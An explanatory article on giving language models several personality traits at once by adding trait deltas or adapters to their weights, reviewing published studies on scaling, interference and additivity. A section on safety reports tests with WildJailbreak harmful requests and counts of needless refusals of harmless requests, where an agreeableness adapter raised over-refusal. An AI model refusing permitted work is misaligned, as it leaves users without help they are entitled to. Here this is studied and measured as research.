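# Adding several personality or value deltas to one language model

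## What a trait delta is and how several are added

Adding personality deltas gives a language model several character traits at once through arithmetic on its parameters. A developer trains a copy of the model to act outgoing, then subtracts the original model's parameters from the copy's. The difference is the delta for that trait. Training a fresh copy of the original to be careless gives a second delta in the same way. Adding both deltas to the original's parameters should produce a model that is outgoing and careless, even though no training run combined the two traits. The technique is a form of model merging, which combines trained models by operating directly on their parameters, without further training.

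### Weights, deltas and scales

A language model turns text into predictions by passing numbers through a long series of matrices, and the entries of those matrices are its weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that researchers often use for personality experiments, has about eight billion of them. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples. It starts from the finished model and shifts the weights a little but leaves their number and arrangement alone, so one can subtract the old weights from the new ones entry by entry:

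delta = fine-tuned weights − starting weights

The result is a list of changes as long as the model itself. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call such a list a task vector. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, call it a personality vector when the training examples show a trait. One can add any number of deltas back to the starting model, each multiplied by a chosen number, its scale:

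new model = starting model + scale₁ × delta₁ + scale₂ × delta₂ + …

The plain sum, also called task arithmetic, multiplies each delta by a scale and adds the results to the original weights. Take a toy model with two weights, 2 and 5. Training it for extraversion moves them to 5 and 9, so the extraversion delta is (3, 4). Training a fresh copy for conscientiousness moves them to 6 and 8, so that delta is (4, 3). With both scales at 1, the new weights are (9, 12), which is farther from the original weights than either fine-tuned model is. With both at 0.5, they are (5.5, 8.5), the average of the two fine-tuned models.

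Adding a single delta at scale 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. Smaller scales weaken the trait, scales above 1 exaggerate it, and a negative scale moves the weights in the opposite direction. Scaling works well for one trait at a time. Sun and colleagues added single deltas to Llama at twenty scales between 0.1 and 2.0 and found a correlation above 0.9 between the scale and the model's score on the trait. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. With the low-agreeableness delta at scale 1, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal, and at scale 2 it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game".

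The subtraction works only if the two models have the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues used only models that started from the same pre-trained weights. Deltas transfer fairly well between models that share this starting point. Sun and colleagues trained their deltas on English dialogues and added them to Korean and Chinese models built on the same Llama model, and the trait scores moved in the intended direction.

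A trait delta is a change to a model's stored weights, and it stays in place whatever text the model processes. Some similar terms refer instead to activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a "trait vector" is a direction in activations, calculated as the difference between the model's average activations under instructions that encourage a trait and under instructions that discourage it. The persona vectors in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) are also directions in activations.

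### Adapters

A full delta for an eight-billion-weight model is another eight billion numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs far fewer. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries. At rank 8, A is 8 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 8, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this method cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

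The pair A and B is called an adapter. Its product, including the fixed factor, is exactly the fine-tuned matrix minus the starting matrix, so it is a delta and the plain sum applies to it layer by layer. Hu and colleagues used this to switch between tasks by subtracting one product from the weights and adding another. Adding the second product without subtracting the first is a small extension of this.

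What one adds has to be the products. Adding the thin matrices first and multiplying afterwards gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms each multiply a matrix from one adapter by a matrix from the other, and no training run optimized these products. The correct sum of two rank-64 products can have rank 128, so it may not fit into one pair of matrices of the original size, but it can be added to the full weight matrix.

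At a single layer, the contributions of two adapters to the output add up, so an input x gives Wx + scale₁ × B₁A₁x + scale₂ × B₂A₂x. Across the whole network they may not add up, because each layer's output goes through nonlinear functions and on to the next layer, whose weights both deltas have also changed. The effects on behaviour add only under a condition that Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call weight disentanglement. Adapters may also be harder to combine than full deltas. Earlier studies discussed in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that models with LoRA adapters merge worse than fully fine-tuned ones, often with a large loss of performance.

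### The Big Five and their poles

Most of the personality work takes its traits from psychology. The Big Five are broad dimensions of personality: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and planning), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and concern for others) and neuroticism (the tendency to feel negative emotions). The NEO Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire, divides each into six facets. Assertiveness, for example, is a facet of extraversion.

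Written examples of the Big Five traits are fairly easy to tell apart. *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) included a classifier for all thirty facets, and only 6.2% of its mistakes confused one Big Five trait with another. The corpus was filtered for clear wording, so the traits are probably harder to tell apart in ordinary text.

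Each trait has a high and a low pole, and the low pole has tendencies of its own. Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, define low conscientiousness as a leaning toward flexibility, spontaneity and the present moment. They trained a separate adapter for each pole, an amplifier for the high one and a suppressor for the low one. For each adapter they wrote a short set of principles, called a constitution. A second language model, the teacher, then used those principles to write pairs of better and worse answers, and the training pushed the model toward the better ones. In a second stage, they trained the model on its own reflections and conversations in character. Sun and colleagues used a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on Big5-Chat, a dataset of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for each of the ten poles.

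Five deltas would be enough if subtracting a high-pole delta gave the low pole, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Baines and colleagues found that reversing the sign of their neuroticism amplifier reduced frustrated outbursts in Google's Gemma-3-27B much as the suppressor did. Sun and colleagues got the expected drop in trait scores when they subtracted high-pole deltas. They also write that subtracting low-pole deltas raised the scores, but in their table all ten subtractions left the score below that of the unmodified model. Subtracting the low-neuroticism delta, for instance, should have made the model more neurotic, but its neuroticism score fell from 2.57 to 1.75. The altered models had started to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which suggests that the subtraction removed some general conversational manner along with the trait. Training a separate delta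 for each pole is safer, and both groups trained ten.

### How researchers score a trait

Researchers usually measure personality with the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 items. Language models often give unreliable answers when they rate themselves, so Sun and colleagues turned the questionnaire into an interview. They told the model to imagine it was a real person, put each item as an open question ("Are you outgoing, sociable?"), and had GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5. Ten people also scored 400 of the replies. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.92, and the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.85. Llama scored 2.80 on extraversion before any change, 4.48 after training on the high pole and 1.95 after training on the low one.

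A second approach scores a model's ordinary answers instead of its questionnaire responses. Baines and colleagues gave the model everyday requests, such as one from a user asking where to start with a messy desk. Another language model, acting as judge, scored how strongly the reply showed each trait, from −4 to 4. Baines and colleagues calibrated this judge against a panel that humans had validated. They also used TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that measures how a model describes itself. The two measures can disagree. As they point out, a very neurotic model might treat neuroticism as bad and choose test answers that deny it.

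The crudest method is counting words. Sun and colleagues asked each model for a 300-word self-introduction and ran the text through LIWC-22, a program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as positive tone or politeness. For each trait they picked five categories, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them. The formula as printed adds every category, so negative-emotion words raise the agreeableness score just as words about friends do, which makes their word-count results less trustworthy.

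Any of these scores can hit a ceiling. Unmodified Llama already scores 4.24 out of 5 for both openness and agreeableness in the interview, and the judge used by Baines and colleagues gives it about 2 for openness, where the maximum is 4. An amplifier for such a trait can look weak simply because the starting score leaves little room for an increase.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers also compare deltas directly before adding them, usually by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two deltas divided by the product of their lengths. For the toy deltas (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the two point in nearly the same direction. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0, so they are orthogonal, or unrelated in direction. Between (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions, it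 is −1. Multiplying a delta by a positive scale doesn't change these values, because the cosine depends only on direction. For a real model, researchers flatten all the changed matrices into a single list, as Baines and colleagues did with their adapters, and apply the same formula to billions of numbers.

### Where the method comes from

Before 2022 several groups had found that averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same start could preserve or even improve their abilities. Ilharco and colleagues instead worked with the delta, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They tried negating a delta, adding several, and combining three by analogy to produce one for a fourth task. To test negation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to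 0.8% with little loss of fluency. To test addition, they used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and eight image-recognition tasks ranging from handwritten digits to satellite pictures. Models with two deltas added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. The deltas for different tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, and Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this was why they interfered so little with one another.

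Adding personality deltas is a harder test than adding image deltas. Two image deltas seldom have to act on the same input, since one may be for photographs of cars and the other for handwritten digits. But extraversion and conscientiousness both shape the answer to the same question. Personality deltas are also more similar to each other. Sun and colleagues report cosine similarities above 0.3 among their ten.

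### Thirty-two profiles from ten deltas

Five traits with two poles each give 32 profiles. Training a separate model for each profile takes 32 runs, while adding takes ten deltas, one for each pole, and combines five of them in each profile. In the setup of Sun and colleagues, one run took about 40 minutes on two GPUs, so adding reduces training time from roughly 21 hours to 7, which is a modest saving. The saving grows quickly with more traits, since ten traits would need 1,024 separate models but only 20 deltas. Deltas can also be scaled to new strengths without further training. Sun and colleagues built 128 models from the same ten deltas by giving each of the 32 profiles four strengths.

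Prompting takes even less effort. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks the ways to give a model a character by effort and effect, with prompting first, then steering the activations, then training. Its summary of prompting is "Gets shockingly far, but not stable". Baines and colleagues hope that deltas will combine the stability of training with control that can be adjusted afterwards. In their 15-turn conversations, the effect of a system prompt for lower openness wore off while that of an adapter held steady, but they tested only one trait, with twenty conversations per condition.

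Adding deltas is useful only if each trait stays recognisable in the combined model. Researchers call it interference when a trait weakens or changes because another delta has been added. Sun and colleagues found looser control with five deltas than with one. This raises the questions of whether traits survive addition, what we can learn from the similarity between two deltas about how they will behave together, and whether merge methods that try to resolve conflicts between deltas, mainly TIES and DARE, work better than a plain sum.

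## Adding all five Big Five deltas at once

Sun and colleagues scored their merged models for all 32 profiles and found that the traits survived addition in weakened form. When a model carries one delta, its score on that trait has a correlation above 0.9 with the delta's scale. With five deltas in a plain sum, the correlation averaged 0.575 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.548 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Describing the wanted personality in a prompt worked better on both models. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the traits interfering with one another, because the single-delta and five-delta experiments used very different scales.

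### Where the ten deltas come from

All ten deltas came from training on BIG5-CHAT, and how that dataset was made affects what the deltas have in common. To build it, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024, *BIG5-CHAT*) took 10,000 social situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each situation, they generated ten replies to one speaker's remark, a high and a low one for each trait. They first fine-tuned models on about 846,000 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. Then, while an ordinary language model wrote each reply, they added a fine-tuned model's next-word preferences to its own, which tilted the reply toward the way people high or low in that trait write.

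Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the same posts, and it recognised the intended pole in 80.4% of the texts they generated to test the method, compared with 93.8% accuracy on real posts. So perhaps a fifth of the training dialogues don't clearly show the intended trait.

All ten poles use the same 10,000 opening remarks, so each delta also contains whatever the model learned about writing short, casual replies. The posts could add more overlap, because an extraverted author also has some level of agreeableness and neuroticism, which may show in the high-extraversion replies. Li and colleagues trained models on one trait at a time and left combinations to future work.

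Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of Llama and ten of Qwen, each on the 10,000 dialogues for one pole, making three passes over the data. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies, rather than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. They write that Li and colleagues had found direct preference optimization less effective for imparting traits, but Li and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two on personality tests. Supervised fine-tuning did better on their reasoning benchmarks with the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which is still a good reason to prefer it.

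### Why the scales stop at 0.4

Sun and colleagues built each of the 32 profiles at scales of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the same scale on all five deltas, which makes 128 models. (Their formula as printed sums over all ten poles, which would add the high and low deltas of each trait together. The count of 32 only works with one pole per trait.)

They stopped at a scale of 0.4 per delta because of scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well a model follows instructions. With a single delta, Llama's score stayed about the same at every scale up to 2.0. With five deltas, it fell once the scales summed to more than 2.0, which is the total when each delta is at 0.4.

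This limit is rough. Sun and colleagues ran AlpacaEval on five-delta models at scales from 0.1 to 0.5. The only total they tried above 2.0 was 2.5, so the score could start to fall anywhere between the two. They also averaged over profiles, so some profiles may degrade earlier than others. They never tried a single delta at a scale above 2.0, so we can't tell whether the damage comes from combining five different deltas or would occur at any total of 2.5.

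The total coefficient would naturally matter if the deltas share a large component, as their cosine similarities above 0.3 suggest. Five deltas at 0.4 then apply the shared part about as strongly as one delta at 2.0 does, while each trait's own part gets only 0.4. If so, the shared part, which nobody intended to add, limits how large the total can be.

The limit makes the traits weak. In the Big Five interview, where a score of 3 is neutral, unmodified Llama scores 4.24 for agreeableness, and training on the low pole reduces that to 1.33. If the score moves in proportion to the scale, a low-agreeableness delta at 0.4 brings it to about 3.1, which is roughly neutral. The same calculation puts low openness at about 3.4, which is still slightly open. The low-neuroticism delta would hardly change the score, since even at full scale it only lowers it from 2.57 to 2.20. A real model may respond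 more steeply at small scales. Sun and colleagues report correlations for their merged models but no trait scores, so it is unclear whether a profile with low agreeableness ever came across as disagreeable.

### How closely the traits followed their scales

The outcome measure is the Pearson correlation between the scale of a trait's delta and the model's score on that trait. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Sun and colleagues plot low-pole deltas at negative scales, so a low-extraversion delta at 0.3 presumably counts as −0.3. A high correlation for extraversion then means that scores tended to rise steadily from models with a strong low-extraversion delta to models with a strong high-extraversion delta.

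These are the correlations with the interview score, next to those for a prompt that describes the same profile:

| Trait | Llama, plain sum | Llama, prompt | Qwen, plain sum | Qwen, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.548 | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.782 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.694 | 0.877 | 0.531 | 0.880 |
| Extraversion | 0.686 | 0.962 | 0.668 | 0.907 |
| Agreeableness | 0.525 | 0.910 | 0.406 | 0.943 |
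| Neuroticism | 0.420 | 0.883 | 0.626 | 0.904 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.834 | 0.548 | 0.883 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For the plain sum on Llama, that share is about a third. The rest comes from sources including the other four deltas, curvature in the response and random variation between answers.

No trait looks inherently hard to combine with the others. Neuroticism did worst on Llama but second best on Qwen, where agreeableness did worst. The strength of the separate deltas doesn't explain the ranking either. On Llama, the models trained on the two poles of agreeableness differ by 3.36 points, the widest gap of any trait, but agreeableness had the second-lowest correlation.

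Word counts from the models' self-introductions gave much lower figures. The plain sum averaged 0.180 on Llama and 0.192 on Qwen, so a trait's scale accounted for only 3 or 4% of the variation in its word score. The lowest value was 0.077, for neuroticism on Llama. The word score itself is probably part of the problem, because it counts some categories in the wrong direction. Prompts also scored low on it, averaging 0.289 on Llama and 0.364 on Qwen.

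### How much of the drop is interference

Sun and colleagues attribute the correlation's fall from above 0.9 to 0.575 to interference. They think the deltas overlap because all of them come from training on personality in dialogue, and that this overlap limits control when the deltas are combined. They may well be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the higher correlation comes from scales up to 2.0 and the lower one from scales up to 0.4. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when nothing else changes.

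To see how much, suppose the score rises in a straight line with the scale, with the same random scatter everywhere. Then

r² = a²v / (a²v + σ²)

where a is the slope of the line, v the variance of the scales and σ² the variance of the scatter. Scales from −2.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, leaving out zero, have a variance of 1.435. Scales from −0.4 to 0.4 have a variance of 0.075, about nineteen times smaller. A correlation of 0.95 over the wide range would therefore fall to 0.57 over the narrow one, with no interference at all. A correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.43.

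Scores flatten out as they approach 1 or 5, so the slope is probably steeper near zero than on average over the whole range, and a single delta at small scales would do better than the calculation suggests. There is also some evidence that the way the deltas combine matters. When Sun and colleagues applied DARE, which changes the deltas but not the scales, the average rose on both models. Computing the single-delta correlation over scales from 0.1 to 0.4 only would settle the question. Sun and colleagues built those models, 40 of the 200 in their single-delta experiment, but report the correlation only for the full range.

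### The prompt baseline

For the comparison in the table, Sun and colleagues left the weights unchanged and described the profile in the system prompt. For each trait, they picked five adjectives for the desired pole from a psychologists' list of 70 pairs of opposites. They set the strength with "very" for high, "a bit" for low and no modifier in between. These prompts beat the plain sum on every trait except openness on Llama, where the two were nearly equal.

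Longer descriptions of each trait, written by ChatGPT, did better still on the interview, averaging 0.888 on Llama and 0.922 on Qwen. The plain sum did beat a method that raises or lowers the activity of neurons linked to a trait, which averaged 0.429 on Llama and 0.327 on Qwen.

The interview probably makes prompts look better than they are. The prompts also had an advantage in range, since going from "a bit" to "very" covers a wide range of intensity, while the deltas covered only the bottom 40% of theirs. Li and colleagues point out that prompts for inducing personality often borrow wording from the questionnaires later used to test it. A model that has just read that it is a very talkative person can answer a question about being talkative without behaving differently elsewhere.

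The word counts partly support this suspicion. With the ChatGPT descriptions, the average on word counts was 0.194 on Llama and 0.186 on Qwen, about the same as the plain sum. But the adjective prompts still did better on this measure, so the suspicion explains only part of the gap. On this evidence, a prompt is the better way to get a particular Big Five profile from either model. The main reason to change the weights instead is that the summed deltas might hold up better over a long conversation, which Sun and colleagues didn't test.

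### What the correlation can't show

Each correlation pairs a trait with its own scale. It gives no information about which other traits moved. Suppose the high-agreeableness delta also makes the model more outgoing:

extraversion score = a × extraversion scale + b × agreeableness scale + scatter

The 32 profiles pair each pole of agreeableness equally often with each pole of extraversion, so the two scales are uncorrelated across the 128 models. The effect of the agreeableness delta therefore acts like extra scatter in the extraversion scores. If b is as large as a and there is no other scatter, the correlation for extraversion is 1/√2, or 0.71. It is also 0.71 if each of the other four deltas affects extraversion half as strongly as the extraversion delta does. Noisy answers could also produce 0.71 without any cross-trait effect. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these cases,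 though they are very different for anyone who wants a model with five separate traits.

Sun and colleagues must have scored each of the 128 models on all five traits to compute the correlations, so the missing information may already exist. Fitting each trait score to all five scales at once would estimate every cross-trait effect, and because the design is balanced, the estimates would not be confounded with one another. Sun and colleagues don't report such a fit.

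A correlation also doesn't measure uniform shifts or the size of a change. If adding five deltas made every model one point more neurotic, the correlation for neuroticism would stay the same. A trait that rises steadily from 2.9 to 3.1 gets the same correlation as one that rises steadily from 1 to 5.

A stable AlpacaEval score up to a total of 2.0 is evidence that the models remained usable, but only weak evidence that the deltas did not interfere with one another. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) examines merged deltas for tasks such as coding and concludes that interference depends on the kind of input as well as on the pair of tasks. A merge could show no interference on prompts in the format of the training data and still show it on raw text. Scores on coding problems were compatible with both zero and moderate interference, so the paper recommends using such benchmarks to decide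 whether a model is fit for release and measuring interference separately. Personality deltas may behave differently from coding deltas.

The effect of adding all five deltas on reasoning is also unknown. Li and colleagues found that training on one trait can change reasoning scores. After supervised fine-tuning, the large Llama model averaged 65.3 on mathematics when trained for low neuroticism and 59.4 when trained for high neuroticism. Sun and colleagues compared the internal activations of Llama and its single-trait versions on school mathematics problems and saw no significant difference, but they report no such comparison for five deltas together.

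### One scale for all five traits

Each merged model uses the same scale for all five deltas, and Sun and colleagues list the lack of separate tuning as a limitation. A person can be very extraverted and only slightly careless, but none of the 128 models has a profile like that. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the strength of one trait can be adjusted while the other four stay fixed.

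Equal scales also waste some of the total scale of 2.0. The deltas differ a lot in strength on Llama, where the full low-agreeableness delta lowers its trait by 2.91 points and the full low-neuroticism delta lowers its trait by 0.37. A developer could keep the total at 2.0 by giving the low-neuroticism delta a scale of 0.8 and the other four 0.3 each. It is an open question whether this would improve the result for neuroticism or just make its delta disturb the others more.

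Sun and colleagues did use unequal scales when they added a trait to a character. They fine-tuned Llama to play Beethoven, then added the character delta at 0.6 and a high-extraversion delta at 1.4, again a total of 2.0, with DARE applied. Beethoven's extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9. When asked whether he was sometimes shy, the original character said he was, while the altered one answered, "Shy? Me? I am not shy." This sum had only two deltas, and extraversion received more than three times the scale of any trait in the five-trait profiles.

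## Adding adapters trained on opposite answers

Sun and colleagues trained each delta on example replies for one pole of a trait, so each delta probably also absorbed the general manner of those replies. To remove that shared part, Baines and colleagues trained each adapter on pairs of answers, written by a teacher model, that differed mainly in the trait. They conclude in *Persona Cartography* (July 2026) that the resulting adapters combine approximately additively. A later project, documented on the persona-curvature wiki (2026), trained 134 adapters on another model with a similar recipe and found that the effects of its mixtures were not additive.

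### One teacher writes both answers

Baines and colleagues adapted Open Character Training, an earlier two-stage method for giving a model a character. Both stages start from a constitution, which describes a model that is like one pole of a trait, is unlike the other pole, and does not vary on the remaining four traits. In the released code, the constitution for each pole consists of twelve first-person statements, two for each of the trait's six facets, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*.

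The first stage is direct preference optimization on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. In early attempts, the teacher wrote the chosen answer and Llama wrote the rejected one. The two answers differed in the trait, but also in length, layout, vocabulary and everything else that separates the teacher's writing from Llama's. An adapter can learn all of these differences, and a high-pole and a low-pole adapter would both learn the ones unrelated to the trait.

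In the final recipe, the teacher writes both the chosen and the rejected answer. Both answers then share the teacher's style, so the trait is the main difference left to learn. Baines and colleagues found that this change reduced the correlations between traits and helped amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite directions. The second stage trains the model on its own reflections and conversations, which teaches it to describe itself as having the trait as well as to act it out.

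The choice of teacher and the adapter rank mattered less. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher instead of GLM-4.5-Air produced adapters that behaved essentially the same. The trained adapters had rank 64, but the trait effects stayed strong when the researchers reduced the adapters to rank 1, which replaces each matrix of changes with a single column times a single row.

They trained ten adapters for each of six models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion weights, and Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. On Llama, every adapter moved its own trait more than any other trait, but all had side effects. A judge scored traits in ordinary answers only for Llama, so what we know about how combined adapters change a model's writing comes from that model alone. The other five were tested only on a knowledge test and on TRAIT, the multiple-choice test of self-description.

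### The adapter that should have done nothing

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter, using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter still changed the models' behaviour, so the training recipe has an effect of its own. In a test of how often a model apologises when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, the control adapter changed Llama's rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. It also changed how frustrated Gemma became when faced with impossible puzzles.

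This matters for sums because every adapter includes the recipe's own effect, which builds up as adapters are added. The cause of this effect is unclear, but it might be the constitution, since an instruction to stay average on everything is still an instruction about how to behave.

The second stage may be another cause. In the 134-adapter project, the adapters from that stage all share one direction, and adding it to the unmodified model raised the share of first-person, in-character answers from 0 to 46%. The persona-curvature wiki's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026) lists a test with trait-free training as still pending, so nobody knows yet whether any training on a model's own transcripts would have the same effect.

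### Two traits at once

In their main example, Baines and colleagues tested Llama with an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness, with one that amplifies extraversion, and with both. The judge scored all five traits each time. With both adapters, the conscientiousness score was close to its value with the suppressor alone, and the extraversion score was close to its value with the amplifier alone.

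Neither adapter targets the other three traits (openness, agreeableness and neuroticism), so those scores moved only through side effects. The combined model behaved roughly like the two single-adapter models, but Baines and colleagues write that the effects on these traits are harder to predict.

Openness and neuroticism were much easier to control when they were the targets. In a second experiment, the researchers combined the amplifiers for these two traits over a grid of scales, including negative ones, and could set the two scores relatively independently. So neither trait is inherently hard to control, but the side effects are hard to forecast, perhaps because they are small and a little noise or interaction changes them a lot.

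Independent control of two traits is a weaker property than additivity. Control is independent if adjusting one adapter leaves the other adapter's trait unchanged. Additivity predicts that each of the five trait scores changes by the sum of the changes that the separate adapters cause. The conscientiousness and extraversion results support independent control of those two traits, which the adapters were meant to change. The other three traits are the most informative for testing additivity, but their results were the least clear.

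### Five traits and a total scale of 2

Baines and colleagues then added five adapters at random scales, using only one pole of each trait. They tested Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Accuracy probably drops little when the scales sum to about 2 or less, but damage is much more likely above that. Results vary widely at the same total because some sets of adapters do more harm than others.

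Sun and colleagues found the same limit on the same Llama model, using a different training method and a test of instruction-following. Their result makes a total of about 2 more credible as a working rule for this model.

The sum of scales is a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. All the adapters have about the same length. If they pointed in unrelated directions, five of them at scale 0.4 would move the weights by 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9 adapter lengths, while one adapter at scale 2 moves them by 2 adapter lengths, even though both sums are 2. Adapters that point in similar directions would move the weights farther for the same sum. This may be one reason the sum predicts MMLU only loosely.

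When Baines and colleagues applied a single trait at strong scales, MMLU scores fell far less on the larger models than on the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models might safely hold many more than five adapters, but they did not test this. The five-adapter experiment measured only knowledge, so it does not show whether all five traits were still recognisable.

### Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

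The most practical combination pairs agreeableness with conscientiousness. Baines and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests written to get around a model's safety training, together with harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. A good model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

The agreeableness amplifier made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests, but also refuse more harmless ones. The constitution's definition of agreeableness includes altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, which may explain why the amplifier didn't make Llama go along with more harmful requests. On a separate test, CoCoNot, the less agreeable model also complied more often. The conscientiousness amplifier had only a small effect on harmful compliance and a negligible one on needless refusals.

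With both amplifiers, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests, and its needless refusals hardly rose. Baines and colleagues call this the important result, and no single adapter achieved it.

This result doesn't fit additivity well, though. If conscientiousness alone barely affects needless refusals, adding it should leave the increase from agreeableness in place. Either the two adapters interact, or the agreeableness adapter was weaker in the combined model, which is possible because the researchers rescaled the adapters for the combination. If it was weaker, the fair comparison is agreeableness alone at the same reduced scale, which might do nearly as well.

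### Ten mixtures from 134 adapters

The researchers on the second project tested directly whether adding adapters also adds their effects on behaviour. They trained one adapter for each of 134 adjectives on Qwen3.5-4B. A hundred of the adjectives are the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's standard markers of the Big Five, and the rest come from a larger lexicon of trait words. As in the recipe of Baines and colleagues, a teacher model wrote both answers in each pair, with the rejected answer written as a character at the opposite pole of the trait. All the adapters started from the same random values and were trained on the same 445 prompts.

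Its write-up is an unreviewed draft blog post dated 8 September 2026, and some of its results are still missing. Anthropic's model Claude compiled the wiki from the project's files. David Africa, who co-wrote *Persona Cartography*, reviewed the project's blog page.

To get a direction for a Big Five trait, the researchers averaged the adapters for adjectives at its high end and subtracted the average for adjectives at its low end. The subtraction cancels whatever the adapters have in common, such as a side effect of the training recipe. They used only adapters from the first training stage. The direction can be added to the unmodified model to raise the trait or subtracted to lower it.

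The persona-curvature wiki's *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* describes the test. The researchers mixed two or three axes, added the mixture to Qwen at several strengths, and had the model answer 24 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 7 on all five traits without knowing which model had written it. The gap is then

gap = change(A + B) − (change(A) + change(B))

where each change is a list of five differences from the unmodified model's scores. If behaviour is additive, the gap is zero apart from measurement error.

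The table corrects the doses given in the draft. The draft gives strengths in units of one adapter's length, but an audit on 8 September found that the reference length had left out a factor of 2 from the adapters' own scaling. According to Personality in weight space's *Behaviour*, a page on the project's companion site, a nominal strength of 2 is one adapter length and a strength of 1 is half. Each table entry is the length of the gap as a percentage of the length of the predicted change. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, and the project calls openness "intellect".

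| Mixture | −1 adapter | −½ adapter | +½ adapter | +1 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion + agreeableness | 52 | 85 | 88 | 57 |
| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 37 | 52 | 61 | 39 |
| Extraversion + emotional stability | 53 | 138 | 145 | 65 |
| Extraversion + openness | 30 | 11 | 51 | 32 |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 40 | 58 | 184 | 58 |
| Agreeableness + emotional stability | 46 | 43 | 49 | 13 |
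| Conscientiousness + emotional stability | 15 | 33 | 65 | 53 |
| Extraversion + agreeableness + openness | 50 | 71 | 60 | 52 |
| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 146 | 118 | 55 | 121 |
| Agreeableness − openness | 71 | 48 | 72 | 47 |

The median gap is 53% of the predicted change and about 2.5 times the project's estimate of the judge's noise. The researchers had decided in advance that the test would pass only if the gap stayed within that noise, so they recorded a failure. The draft concludes that adding weights does not give independent control over each behaviour.

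### How much of the gap is real

The true departure from additivity is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The noise estimate of 0.317 points comes from the judge's scores for the unmodified model, which produces identical text every time and so should get identical scores. The estimate appears to describe the error in one set of scores, but the gap for a pair combines at least three sets, one for the mixture and one for each axis. If their errors are independent, the combined error is about √3 × 0.317, or 0.55 points. The median gap was 0.78 points, which is 1.4 times that figure. The estimate also leaves out the variation that comes from judging different texts on only 24 prompts.

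The effect of dose also fits measurement error better than an interaction. An interaction depends on the product of the two changes, so doubling both doses should double the predicted change but roughly quadruple the interaction, which would raise the percentage gap. Measurement error stays about the same size, so its percentage should fall. In the table, the median gap falls from about 60% at half an adapter to 51% at a full one.

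Scaling may also have created part of the gap. The researchers shrank each mixture so that it wouldn't be a larger change than a single axis, which leaves roughly 71% of each axis in a pair. The published formula compares the result with the full effect of both axes. If the analysis did not shrink the prediction to match, even a perfectly additive model would show a gap of 29% for two axes, or 42% for three. Three of the 40 gaps are 15% or lower, which is some evidence that the prediction was on the right scale, but the wiki's description is not enough to confirm this.

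Some mixtures missed by too much for any of this to explain. The worst overall was extraversion minus conscientiousness, the combination that Baines and colleagues used as their main example of success. The table doesn't support, as a general rule, the companion site's conclusion that mixtures compose when the axes reinforce each other and fail when they oppose each other. Agreeableness minus openness did about as well as most of the sums, while extraversion plus emotional stability missed by around 140% at half strength. According to the persona-curvature wiki itself, the pattern rests on one clearly failing mixture out of two.

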